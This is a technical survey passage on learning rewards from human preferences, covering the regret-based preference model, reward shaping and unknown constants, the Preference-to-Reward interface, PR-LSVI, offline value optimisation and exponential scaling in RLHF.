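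Knox and colleagues propose including segments that end early as a partial remedy. After the goal, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the learner fixes the reward there at zero. Two three-step segments can then have different numbers of steps that count toward their partial returns. Suppose one segment reaches the goal on its third step, and another reaches it on its first and then waits for two. If each step up to the goal earns −1, their partial returns are −3 and −1, and people prefer the early finisher with probability 0.88. If each of those steps earned 1 instead, that probability would be 0.12.

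But the zero is an assumption about the person that the comparisons do not test. Knox and colleagues point out that people may value finishing for reasons beyond the task itself, such as freeing the agent to do other useful work.

### What happened in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment before they had fully explained it. In the task, a van on a 10-by-10 grid earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers recruited people online, taught them these rules in terms of dollars, and let them drive the van before asking them to compare pairs of three-step segments. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 for poor answers on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied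 1,812 preferences.

In the first 1,437 of these, the two segments of a pair always had the same number of steps before the end. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward to them, assuming partial return, and computed the best policy for that reward. Under the true reward, this policy scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. They then collected more preferences, including pairs with early endings, and on the full data the same method came close to the best policy. To check the cause, they removed only the pairs with early endings from the full data, and the score fell back to −12.7.

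A score this low probably comes from a van that keeps driving. The evaluation discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so driving forever at a reward of -1 per step adds up to -1,000, a loss twenty times the size of the reward for a delivery. This result comes from a single small task, but a simulation on 100 random grids gave a similar one. When preferences were generated from partial returns, fitting without early endings produced near-optimal policies less often.

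### The regret-based preference model

Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge segments by partial return at all. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, one segment might show the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another might show it taking two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either segment, although most would surely prefer the first. Their other example compares a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape incurs a penalty and the imminent crash has not yet incurred one, so the first car's segment has the higher partial return.

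Their alternative, the regret-based preference model, replaces rewards with advantages:

$$\Pr(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{(s,a)\in\sigma_i}A(s,a).$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two segments, and $G_i$ is the total advantage of segment $i$. The name comes from calling $-G_i$ the segment's regret, which is unrelated to the learner's regret defined earlier. In the example, the two steps towards the goal are the best available, so their total advantage is 0. The two steps away reduce the return by 2 directly and by another 2 through the longer journey back, so their total advantage is −4. The model predicts that people prefer the first segment with probability 0.98.

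When every action has a deterministic result, the total advantage has a simpler form:

$$G_i=\text{partial return}+V(\text{last state})-V(\text{first state}).$$

The judge credits a segment for the value of its last state and allows for the value of its first. If both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the last values are zero and the first values cancel, so the two models agree. They disagree about segments that stop before the episode ends, and they can also disagree about whole episodes when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, a judge who goes by returns favors that episode because of the prize, while a judge who goes by advantages counts the purchase against it because the ticket was a bad bet.

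Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the set of best policies, even if the judge is noiseless and episodes vary in length. A segment containing only best actions has a total advantage of zero, and every other segment has a lower total. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each state. A constant added to the reward that made long routes attractive would change the advantages and therefore the ranking.

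Shaping changes the reward but leaves advantages unchanged, so comparisons based on advantages cannot detect it, whichever segments people see. Noisy comparisons of segments of any length therefore determine how to act, but not the reward or the value of each state. If people judged by partial return instead, the same kind of comparisons would determine the reward completely.

The regret-based preference model predicted people's preferences modestly better than partial return did. Knox and colleagues scored each model on preferences not used to fit it, taking the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. Random guessing scores 0.69, and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and the regret-based model 0.57, roughly equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of 54% and 56%. A more flexible model, with a free weight for each of the three terms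 in the formula above, scored 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, its weights were 0.94 on the value of the last state and −0.53 on the value of the first. So these participants weighed where a segment led almost as much as what it earned, but where it began only about half as much. They had learned the true rewards beforehand, and the two models disagreed on many of the pairs, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

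The choice of preference model affected policy learning most when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the human preferences into smaller training sets and fitted a reward to each. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies, provided that the early endings were included. With about 18 to 90, the regret-based model did so more often. That model is harder to fit because the advantages depend on the best policy for the learner's current reward estimate, which changes during fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated the advantages using a set of policies computed in advance.

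### Mistaking advantage for reward

Nearly all reward learning from preferences assumes that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why this method works as well as it does even if people judge by advantage. Both preference models apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums over steps. If the sums contain advantages but the learner assumes they contain rewards, it will fit the advantage function and then treat it as a reward.

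With a perfect fit this is harmless, because the advantage function is itself a shaped version of the reward. The potential of each state is its value. In the two-step example the potentials are then 3 at the start, 3 at $u$ and 1 at $v$, and the shaped rewards are

$$a:\ 0+3-3=0,\qquad u:\ 3-3=0,\qquad b:\ 1+1-3=-1,\qquad v:\ 1-1=0.$$

By the derivation above, every state now has value zero, so the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The discount factor has no effect because it only multiplies future values of zero.

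Such a reward should also be easier to learn from, and tests in 100 environments supported this. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, improved faster with the exact advantages as its reward than with the true reward. Advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences gave a smaller but still clear improvement. So two rewards that lead to the same best policy can differ considerably in how quickly a value-based method finds it.

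Errors in the fit bring back the problem of episode length. The best action in each state should have an advantage of zero, but adding a constant to all the fitted advantages does not affect how well they predict comparisons between segments of equal length. Suppose the best action in every state has a fitted advantage of +0.1. Each pass through a loop of four such actions then adds 0.4 to the return, so the learner can increase its return by never finishing. If the fitted advantage is −0.1 instead, each extra step lowers the return, so the learner does better by finishing as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

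Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs, covering 90 small grid worlds with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences, segments of one or two steps, and noisy or noiseless judges. In each run they compared two ways of using the fitted function. One treated it as a reward and computed the best policy for it. The other took the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state, a choice that adding a constant cannot change. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better method was the one predicted by the sign of the best loop's total and whether the task called for finishing. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

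The seemingly low figure of seven runs in a hundred comes from tiny environments, with all the preferences generated by the regret-based preference model. The researchers warn against assuming that the mistake is harmless. Adding steps in an absorbing state with reward zero moved the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

Subtracting the highest fitted number in each state would force the maximum there to zero. On the 90 grid worlds, this removed the difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues advise against it, however, because it can do damage if people judge by partial return after all. In the two-step example, the learner would then have fitted the true rewards of 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$, 3 at $u$ and 1 at $v$. The subtraction leaves −1 for $a$ and 0 for everything else, so $b$ wrongly looks best. Taking the action with the highest fitted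 number would also wrongly select $b$, since it has the higher immediate reward.

### Normalisation and termination in practice

Deep learning systems have usually chosen a value for the unknown constant. Knox and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that Christiano and co-workers, whose 2017 work popularised using neural networks to learn rewards from comparisons, normalised the learned reward. Normalising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing only rescales the rewards, which is harmless, but subtracting the average sets the constant according to which steps happen to be in the data.

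Suppose half of the delivery van's recorded steps are on ordinary road, with a reward of −1, and half are on brick, with a reward of −2. The average is −1.5, and subtracting it changes the reward to +0.5 on ordinary road and −0.5 on brick. A van that can circle on ordinary road now gets a positive reward at every step. If all the data had come from ordinary road, the average would have been −1 and the reward for each step of circling would have been 0.

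Other systems choose the constant in ways that reflect the person's wishes no better. Knox and colleagues list the 2021 PEBBLE system, which passes the reward through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, and a 2023 method by Hejna and Sadigh, which adds a penalty that favours small numbers. They note that none of these papers discusses what the choice assumes about the person. The 2026 anchored reward model described earlier instead measures the constant, using extra judgements against fixed thresholds.

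Christiano and co-workers also gave every episode the same length, which makes the arbitrary constant harmless. In the route example, let every episode last ten steps, so that the robot on the short route reaches the goal after three and waits there for seven. If waiting is worth 0, the returns are −3 and −10. Adding 2 to every step, including the waiting, gives

$$3\times 1+7\times 2=17\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times 1=10.$$

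Both returns have gone up by 20, and the short route still leads by 7. But the learner now has to learn the reward for waiting relative to the reward for driving, and it must do so from comparisons in which people see the robot wait. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths became common partly because learning did so badly without them, though they found no paper that gave this reason for the practice.

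Normalisation can also separate rewards that are too similar. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They found that a reward network trained on comparisons gave nearly the same reward to very different steps, which makes it hard to learn a policy. Normalising enlarges the differences but also the errors, so they train several networks, normalise each one's rewards separately, and then average them. Without this procedure, their method's average score on nine sets of simulated robot data fell from 82.9 to 80.3.

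When they applied the same normalisation to the true rewards, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the normalisation made the value estimates inaccurate. Episode length may also have contributed. For two of the three simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, an episode ends when the robot falls, so moving the zero point of the reward changes how much staying upright is worth. The published average combines all nine datasets, so we can't use it to separate the two explanations.

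### Estimation errors are not shifts

Value-based learning can also go wrong because the fitted reward is simply inaccurate, and from the outside this may look much the same. The main concern of Tu and colleagues is an error of this kind. In their small example, the data contain four trajectories:

- $s_1\to s_3\to s_5$
- $s_1\to s_4\to s_6$
- $s_2\to s_4\to s_5$
- $s_2\to s_4\to s_6$

The best route from $s_1$ goes through $s_3$ to $s_5$. The true reward for the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 2, but the fitted reward is 3. A value-based method joins the first half of one recorded trajectory to the second half of another (stitching). It finds the route $s_1\to s_4\to s_5$, which appears nowhere in the data, and the error of 1 makes that route look best.

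No shift could have produced this mistake. Write $u_{145}$ for the utility of the stitched route, and name the others in the same way. If rewards are additive,

$$u_{145}=u_{146}+u_{245}-u_{246},$$

because the extra steps cancel. The stitched route's lead over the best one is therefore $u_{146}+u_{245}-u_{246}-u_{135}$. This contains two utilities with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so a constant added to every trajectory drops out. It would drop out even if the constant were different for $s_1$ and $s_2$, since each start contributes one of each sign. Enough noisy comparisons of the four recorded trajectories would thus reveal that the stitched route is worse, although nobody had ever seen it.

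More comparisons of the same kind help against an estimation error but not against a shift. If no more are available, the learner can stitch more cautiously. DTR, a method from Tu and colleagues, combines a value-based learner with a sequence model that imitates recorded trajectories with high returns, and relies on imitation most heavily early in training. With human preference labels, it averaged 82.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 73.3 for IQL, a purely value-based method. The IQL figure comes from another group's benchmark, so part of the gap may reflect differences in set-up. Cautious stitching does not correct for an unknown constant. In the route example, a learner that stays close to recorded trajectories and favors high returns would still pick the 10-step route once every step has a reward of 1.

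### Using the reward in another environment

One reason to learn a reward, and not just a policy, is to reuse it when the environment changes. Shaping that was invisible in the old environment can then lead to the wrong choice. In a modified version of the two-step example, the results of the actions are swapped, so that $a$ now leads to $v$ and $b$ leads to $u$. The learner keeps its old table of rewards for each state and action.

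| Reward used | Total for $a$ | Total for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $0+1=1$ | $1+3=4$ |
| Shaped | $2+2=4$ | $0+1=1$ |
| Exact advantages | $0+0=0$ | $-1+0=-1$ |

The correct choice is now $b$, but the shaped reward and the advantages both favour $a$, which loses the person 3. In the old environment, all three rewards gave the same best policy and predicted the same choices between full trajectories. The shaped reward for $a$ still includes the potential of $u$, even though $a$ no longer leads there. Ending the episode after the first action would cause a similar problem. The person would want $b$, which earns 1 at once, but the shaped reward is 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

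A shaped reward would remain valid after the environment changed if the learner stored it as a function of the next state too, with the correct potentials for the new steps. But those steps never occurred in the old environment, so the comparisons don't determine their rewards.

The 2022 experiments of Knox and colleagues include a milder test of reuse, which applied the rewards learned from human preferences in the delivery task to 100 new maps with the same underlying rules. The partial-return and regret-based preference models did about equally well at four of the training-set sizes, including the largest and the smallest. Partial return did worse at the others, and with training sets of about 90 and 360 preferences it fell short of near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the regret-based model.

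This is encouraging for reuse, but the form of the reward probably helped. Knox and colleagues fitted one weight to each feature of the map, such as a coin, a roadblock or a brick surface. These few weights cannot represent a separate potential for every cell of the grid, so the learner could not learn most of the shaping that the comparisons allow. A neural network that takes the van's position as input does not have this restriction.

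## Value-based learning once the shift is fixed

When all episodes have the same length, the unknown shift does not affect which policy is best, so the learner can fix the shift by giving a reference trajectory a utility of zero. Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a general method for running existing reinforcement learning algorithms on comparisons. Their method is the most direct response to the first reason Chen and colleagues gave in 2022, that hidden rewards prevent the learner from estimating values.

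### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues call their method the Preference-to-Reward interface, or P2R. It sits between a reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. The algorithm acts in the environment as usual. Whenever it needs a reward, it passes a trajectory to the interface, which returns a number called the label.

The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one (the confidence set). It runs a random policy once to obtain the reference trajectory $\tau_0$, then handles each trajectory $\tau$ as follows.

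1. If $\tau$ already has a label, return that label again.
2. For every candidate $r$ still in the set, compute $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$. If these differences all lie within $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, return any one of them, without asking the person.
3. Otherwise, have the person compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times, and record the fraction $\bar o$ of comparisons that $\tau$ wins.
4. Take as the label $\hat r$ the number between $-H$ and $H$ whose predicted win rate $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to $\bar o$.
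5. Drop every candidate that fits the measured labels badly, meaning that the sum of $(r(\tau_i)-r(\tau_0)-\hat r_i)^2$ over the trajectories compared so far exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Return $\hat r$.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the town also has a smaller delivery that pays 1, and the random policy happens to take the road and make the best delivery in the town. This trip has utility 3 and becomes the reference.

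| Trip | Utility | Win rate against the reference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, best town delivery | 3 | (reference) | 0 |
| Road, smaller town delivery | 2 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Track, best town delivery | 2 | 0.27 | −1 |
| Track, best harbour delivery | 5 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Track, smaller town delivery | 1 | no comparison needed | −2 |

Nobody has to judge the last trip, because all the remaining candidates assign it about −2. The reward is additive, and taking the track instead of the road lowers it by 1, while making the smaller delivery lowers it by another 1. Under the labels, the road is worth 0 and the track is worth $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12\cdot 2=0.5$. Their true values are 3 and 3.5, so the track is better by 0.5 in both cases.

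A reference also gives the labels a known range, which exploration methods need. If returns lie between 0 and 5, labels lie between −5 and 5, and a starting estimate of 5 is optimistic again. In the earlier two-step example, a learner with an unknown constant in its reward kept repeating action $b$. If the reference is the trajectory through $v$, action $b$ gets a label of 0 and action $a$ gets a label of 1, so the learner drops $b$ after one try and settles on $a$.

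### What the theorem guarantees

Besides the known link with a slope of at least $\alpha$, the theorem of Wang and colleagues needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. They call an algorithm $g(\epsilon)$-robust if it still finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when the reward of each trajectory is off by up to $g(\epsilon)$. Such an algorithm, run through the interface, finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in as many episodes as it needs with observed rewards. The number of comparisons is at most

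$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The quantity $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, roughly the number of times a learner can be badly wrong about a new trajectory after fitting all the earlier ones. For a table of rewards it is about the number of state-action pairs.

The proof bounds how many times the interface asks the person for comparisons. The interface asks only when two candidate rewards differ by at least $2\epsilon_0$ on the new trajectory, so at least one of them is wrong by $\epsilon_0$ or more. This can happen at most about $d$ times. Each time, $m$ comparisons give the win rate to within about $1/\sqrt m$, and therefore the utility difference to within about $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$. The labels must be accurate enough for the true reward to remain a candidate through all $d$ rounds of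 elimination, which takes $m$ of order $d/(\alpha^2\epsilon_0^2)$. Multiplying by $d$ and substituting $\epsilon_0 = g(\epsilon)/2$ gives the bound.

The unknown constant also increases the dimension $d$, which has to cover every candidate reward with any constant added. If the reward is linear in a list of features, this adds only one dimension. For arbitrary reward classes, Wang and colleagues can only show that the dimension grows to at most about $H d^{1.5}/\epsilon$.

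Their tabular example uses UCBVI-BF, which plans by Bellman backups and adds a bonus to uncertain estimates. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the interface needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\right)\ \text{episodes and}\quad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons.}$$

Doubling the number of states doubles the upper bound on episodes and quadruples the upper bound on comparisons. For ten states, four actions and five steps, the bound on comparisons is $8/\alpha^2$ times the bound on episodes. This factor is at least 128 for the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Both bounds hide constants, and the actual numbers may be much lower, but the bounds do not show that the person has less to do than the robot.

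In this example, the person would also compare each of only about 40 trajectories with the reference a great many times, and the proof assumes that every answer is an independent draw. Someone who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about an extension in which people rank many items at once, because they think one person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

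Still, the two alternatives have worse problems. Asking for a comparison after every episode makes the person's work grow with the length of training and pauses the learner each time. Fitting the whole reward before training starts requires data from all the relevant parts of the environment, and collecting that data is as hard an exploration problem as reinforcement learning itself. The interface leaves exploration to the algorithm running on top of it.

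In the tabular setting, any algorithm tolerates reward errors of order $\epsilon/H$. For other algorithms, Wang and colleagues give a conversion that replaces each reward with a coin toss between $+2H$ and $-2H$, weighted so that its average is proportional to the original reward. A tiny error in the reward barely changes the odds, so it rarely changes what the algorithm does. But an algorithm that needs $C$ episodes then tolerates errors of only $1/C$, and substituting this into the bound makes the number of comparisons required from the person grow with $C^2$.

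### Comparing single steps or whole episodes

UCBVI-BF needs a reward after every step, and a comparison of two whole episodes does not provide one. Wang and colleagues get the tabular bounds by treating a single state-action pair as an incomplete trajectory. The person then compares single steps, and the label of a step is $r(s,a)-r(s_0,a_0)$, where $(s_0,a_0)$ is a fixed reference step. An ordinary value-based algorithm can use these labels directly. The labels also work with function approximation, for example in GOLF, which keeps every value function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and acts on the most optimistic one.

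This refutes a broad reading of the 2022 claim, that hidden rewards alone rule out value-based learning. The method asks people to judge single steps, which can be hard in isolation, whereas Chen and colleagues let the learner compare only whole episodes. It also subtracts the reference reward once per step, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if all episodes have the same length. Under that condition, the labels also lead to the right policy if people follow the regret-based preference model, because the labels are then advantages minus a constant.

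When people compare whole trajectories, the interface returns one number per episode, so the algorithm using it must be able to learn from episode-level feedback. Wang and colleagues use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps a set of models that explain the data well and runs the policy with the highest value under any of them. They also adapt OMLE to fit the comparisons directly, without the interface, so that the number of comparisons grows linearly with $d$ instead of cubically. However, finding the most optimistic pair of policy and model can be computationally very hard, and an ordinary Bellman backup does not solve it.

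### Value iteration from whole-trajectory comparisons

If the utility is additive, a learner can fit step rewards to comparisons of whole episodes and plan with them using ordinary backups. Exploration is harder. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that earlier algorithms with regret guarantees, including that of Chen and colleagues, search among policies or models under constraints on whole trajectories. This search takes time at least exponential in episode length, even in small tabular problems.

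Their own algorithm, PR-LSVI, runs in polynomial time with the logistic link. It assumes that each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and that both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them. A table is the special case with one feature per pair. The features of a trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$, are the sum of the features of its steps. Each round has five stages:

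1. Fit the reward weights to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise where the comparisons have revealed less.
3. Compute values from the last step back to the first, by regression on the recorded transitions. Add noise to these estimates too, and use the largest possible future value where data are scarce.
4. Run the policy that is greedy for these values, and also run the greedy policy of the previous round.
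5. Ask the person to compare the two trajectories only if random draws of the reward weights disagree enough about the difference in utility.

The noise replaces the usual exploration bonus. Comparisons concern whole trajectories, so the natural bonus does as well:

$$b(\tau)=\sqrt{\phi(\tau)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(\tau)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ starts as the identity and grows with each comparison, in the direction of the difference between the two trajectories' features. This bonus can't be used in a backup because of the square root. Suppose two steps, $x$ and $y$, have separate features and the learner has made no comparisons. A trajectory that takes $x$ twice has a bonus of $\sqrt{2^2}=2$, while one that takes $y$ and then $x$ has a bonus of $\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$. A single step has a bonus of 1, so taking $x$ second adds 1 after $x$ but about 0.41 after $y$. So the best second action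 may depend on the first, even though the person's utility is additive.

Random noise avoids this problem. The learner draws one number for $x$ and one for $y$, say 0.8 and −0.3, and adds them to the rewards. Taking $x$ twice then adds 1.6 to the return, and taking each once adds 0.5. The noise on a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so the reward stays Markov and ordinary value iteration finds the best policy for it. If each number is drawn with standard deviation 1, the noise on the two trajectories has standard deviations of 2 and 1.41, the same as the bonuses. The noise therefore represents the uncertainty about whole trajectories.

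A random draw may make an uncertain trajectory look worse, but a bonus always makes it look better. Wu and Sun prove that the draws are optimistic with at least a constant probability, and that this is enough to keep regret low.

PR-LSVI uses the previous policy as a moving reference instead of fixing a reference trajectory. The comparisons never reduce the noise in a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant cancels in the regret analysis, which uses the difference in value between the current policy and the previous one. Comparing against the previous policy is also more informative than comparing two runs of one policy, which become nearly identical as the policy grows more deterministic.

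Wu and Sun measure regret as the shortfall in expected utility of both policies, summed over $T$ rounds. With a query threshold of $\epsilon$ it is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\epsilon T\sqrt d+\sqrt T\,d^3H^{5/2}\gamma+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\right),$$

and the number of comparisons is at most $\tilde O(d^4\gamma^4/\epsilon^2)$. Here $\gamma=\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward weights and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the link.

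A higher threshold takes less of the person's time but increases regret. Over a million rounds, and ignoring all factors except $T$ and $\epsilon$, a threshold of 0.001 allows a million comparisons and gives regret of order 1,000. A threshold of about 0.03 needs only about 1,000 comparisons but gives regret of about 32,000. An earlier lower bound by Sekhari and co-workers shows that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff as $T$ grows.

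The other factors are enormous. With 40 state-action pairs, $d^{17/2}$ alone is about $4\times10^{13}$. Wu and Sun say that these factors may be loose, and the theorem is best read as a proof that the problem is tractable. It shows that planning by value iteration can work despite an unknown shift and feedback on whole episodes, if the utility is additive and the linear model holds.

### Pessimism with a reference

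An offline learner cannot try an action to check whether its estimate is too high. The usual safeguard is pessimism, which means evaluating each policy under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. An unknown constant can make this evaluation arbitrary. Suppose two candidate rewards fit the comparisons equally well and give the following values to two new policies, $A$ and $B$, and to the policy that produced the data.

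| Candidate | Recorded policy | Policy $A$ | Policy $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | | 2 | 1 |

The pessimistic choice is $A$. Adding 2 to every utility under the first candidate doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, but the values in the first row become 2, 5 and 3, and the worst cases become 2 for $A$ and 2.5 for $B$. The pessimistic choice therefore switches to $B$.

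Subtracting the value of the recorded policy under each candidate removes the problem. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, give the objective that Zhan and co-workers introduced for this setting:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r,\,P}\ \big(V^{\pi}_{r,P}-V^{\mu}_{r}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data, and the minimum is over the rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $P$ consistent with the data. In the example, $A$ beats $\mu$ by at least 2 and $B$ beats it by at least 1, with or without the added constant. The learner now maximises a guaranteed improvement over $\mu$, and comparisons can establish such an improvement.

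Solving this problem exactly is difficult because the inner minimum requires a search over classes of reward and transition functions, which the learner has to repeat as the policy changes. Kang and Oh had earlier proposed APPO, which replaces the minimum with a penalty and alternates between improving a policy and estimating its values. APPO can be run in practice, but its guarantee requires data in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the method of Zhan and co-workers, so halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. Kang and Oh also report that APPO's training is often unstable.

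### Preference-based Value Optimization

The newer method, Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO), changes how the learner fits its values. A standard method makes each value match the fitted reward $\hat r$ plus the value of the next state, which requires $\hat r$ to be right at each step. Comparisons support a weaker guarantee, which covers only the difference between two trajectories' fitted returns. With $M$ comparisons, the average squared error in that difference is at most of order $\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/M$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

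PVO begins from a candidate value function $f$ and works out the reward for which $f$ would be exactly right, which Kang and Oh call the induced reward:

$$r_f(s,a)=f_h(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a').$$

It then chooses $f$ so that the induced reward and the fitted reward agree about differences between recorded trajectories. The quantity to minimise is the value alignment loss,

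$$\sum_n\Big(\big[r_f(\tau_n^0)-r_f(\tau_n^1)\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau_n^0)-\hat r(\tau_n^1)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of $r$ over the steps of $\tau$, and $n$ runs over the recorded pairs.

The two-step example shows the difference. Suppose that $f$ holds the person's true values and that fitting the comparisons has produced the shaped reward.

| Step | Value $f$ | Induced reward | Fitted reward | Error at this step |
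|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| State $u$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Action $b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State $v$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The standard step-by-step loss is $4+4+1+1=10$, so it penalises correct values. The errors cancel on each trajectory, so both rewards give the same returns, 3 and 2, and the value alignment loss is zero. It is also zero for the shaped values, which lead to the same actions.

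A loss of zero is enough to find the best policy if the recorded pairs cover all trajectories. By construction, $f$ solves the Bellman equation for its induced reward, so the greedy policy for $f$ is best for that reward. If the induced and fitted rewards agree on every difference between trajectories, they differ only by a shift and have the same best policy.

With limited data, a low loss shows agreement only on the recorded pairs, and PVO has no pessimistic term to guard against errors elsewhere. Kang and Oh measure coverage with a uniform concentrability coefficient, which in offline learning is usually bounded only if the data cover every policy the learner might consider, not just the best one. In return, PVO regains the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate without a minimum over reward functions.

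The practical version of PVO uses neural networks and compares recorded segments of equal length. Kang and Oh report that it consistently outperformed strong baselines on simulated control tasks, and that replacing the standard loss with value alignment improved learning from preference data. Because the segments have equal length, PVO does not solve the earlier problem of tasks where the agent's actions determine when an episode ends.

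### The price of a flat link

Every guarantee so far depends on how flat the link can become. For the logistic link, step rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, Wu and Sun give the constant as

$$\kappa=2+e^{H}+e^{-H}.$$

This is one divided by the slope at the largest possible difference in utility, $H$.

| Steps $H$ | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 150 | 23,000 |
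| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 20 | 485 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ |

The bounds on comparisons for the Preference-to-Reward interface and PR-LSVI both grow with $\kappa^2$, as does the reward error in Kang and Oh. Lengthening episodes from 5 steps to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons needed to guarantee the same accuracy by about 21,000.

$\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of the utilities, and episode length matters only because it widens that range. If all trajectories have utilities within 1 of each other, $\kappa$ is 5.1 however long they are. It is also 5.1 for comparisons of single steps, whose rewards differ by at most 1. The interface therefore avoids the exponential growth in exactly the case where it works with ordinary value-based algorithms.

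Learning from whole trajectories can also avoid the exponential factor if the learner chooses its comparisons well. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that made the 2022 claim) studies a language model that gives one response to each prompt, and traces the exponential factor to comparisons against a weak opponent. Suppose two responses have utilities of 9 and 10. Against an opponent with utility 0, their win rates are 0.99988 and 0.99995, a gap that would take a huge number of comparisons to detect. Against an opponent with utility 9, their win rates are 0.50 and 0.73.

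Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals. It starts with the initial model as the opponent and trains a policy to win as often as the best policy would. If the opponent is far below the best policy, that target is close to 1, and a policy that comes near it must beat the opponent's utility by at least a constant amount. This policy becomes the next opponent. After about $R_{\max}$ intervals, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the utilities, the opponent is good enough for the remaining differences to show up clearly in the win rates. The number of comparisons is at most

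$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

This answers a question that Xie and co-workers raised in 2024, when they conjectured that the exponential might be unavoidable. A seventh power still grows quickly. At a range of 10 it is ten million, which is more than $\kappa$ but less than $\kappa^2$, and the advantage becomes very large only for larger ranges. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, but an appendix relaxes this assumption.

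An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model in place of human judges, gave some support to the diagnosis. When one of the two responses always came from the initial model, the trained model's win rate against the initial model rose from 86.8% after the second round of training to 89.4% after the third. When both responses came from the current model, it rose from 87.0% to 91.2%. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons, while XPO, an earlier exploration method whose bound is exponential, won 73.0%. This small difference is weak evidence about how the two methods scale with the range of the utilities.

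Later work has not always kept the improvement. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same kind of regret, based on win probabilities, and add a bonus for responses unlike those in past comparisons. In theory, the size of this bonus is again proportional to one over the smallest slope, so it grows exponentially with the scale of the reward. In the version they run, they instead set the size from the typical uncertainty of past comparisons, so the exponential factor affects only the proof.

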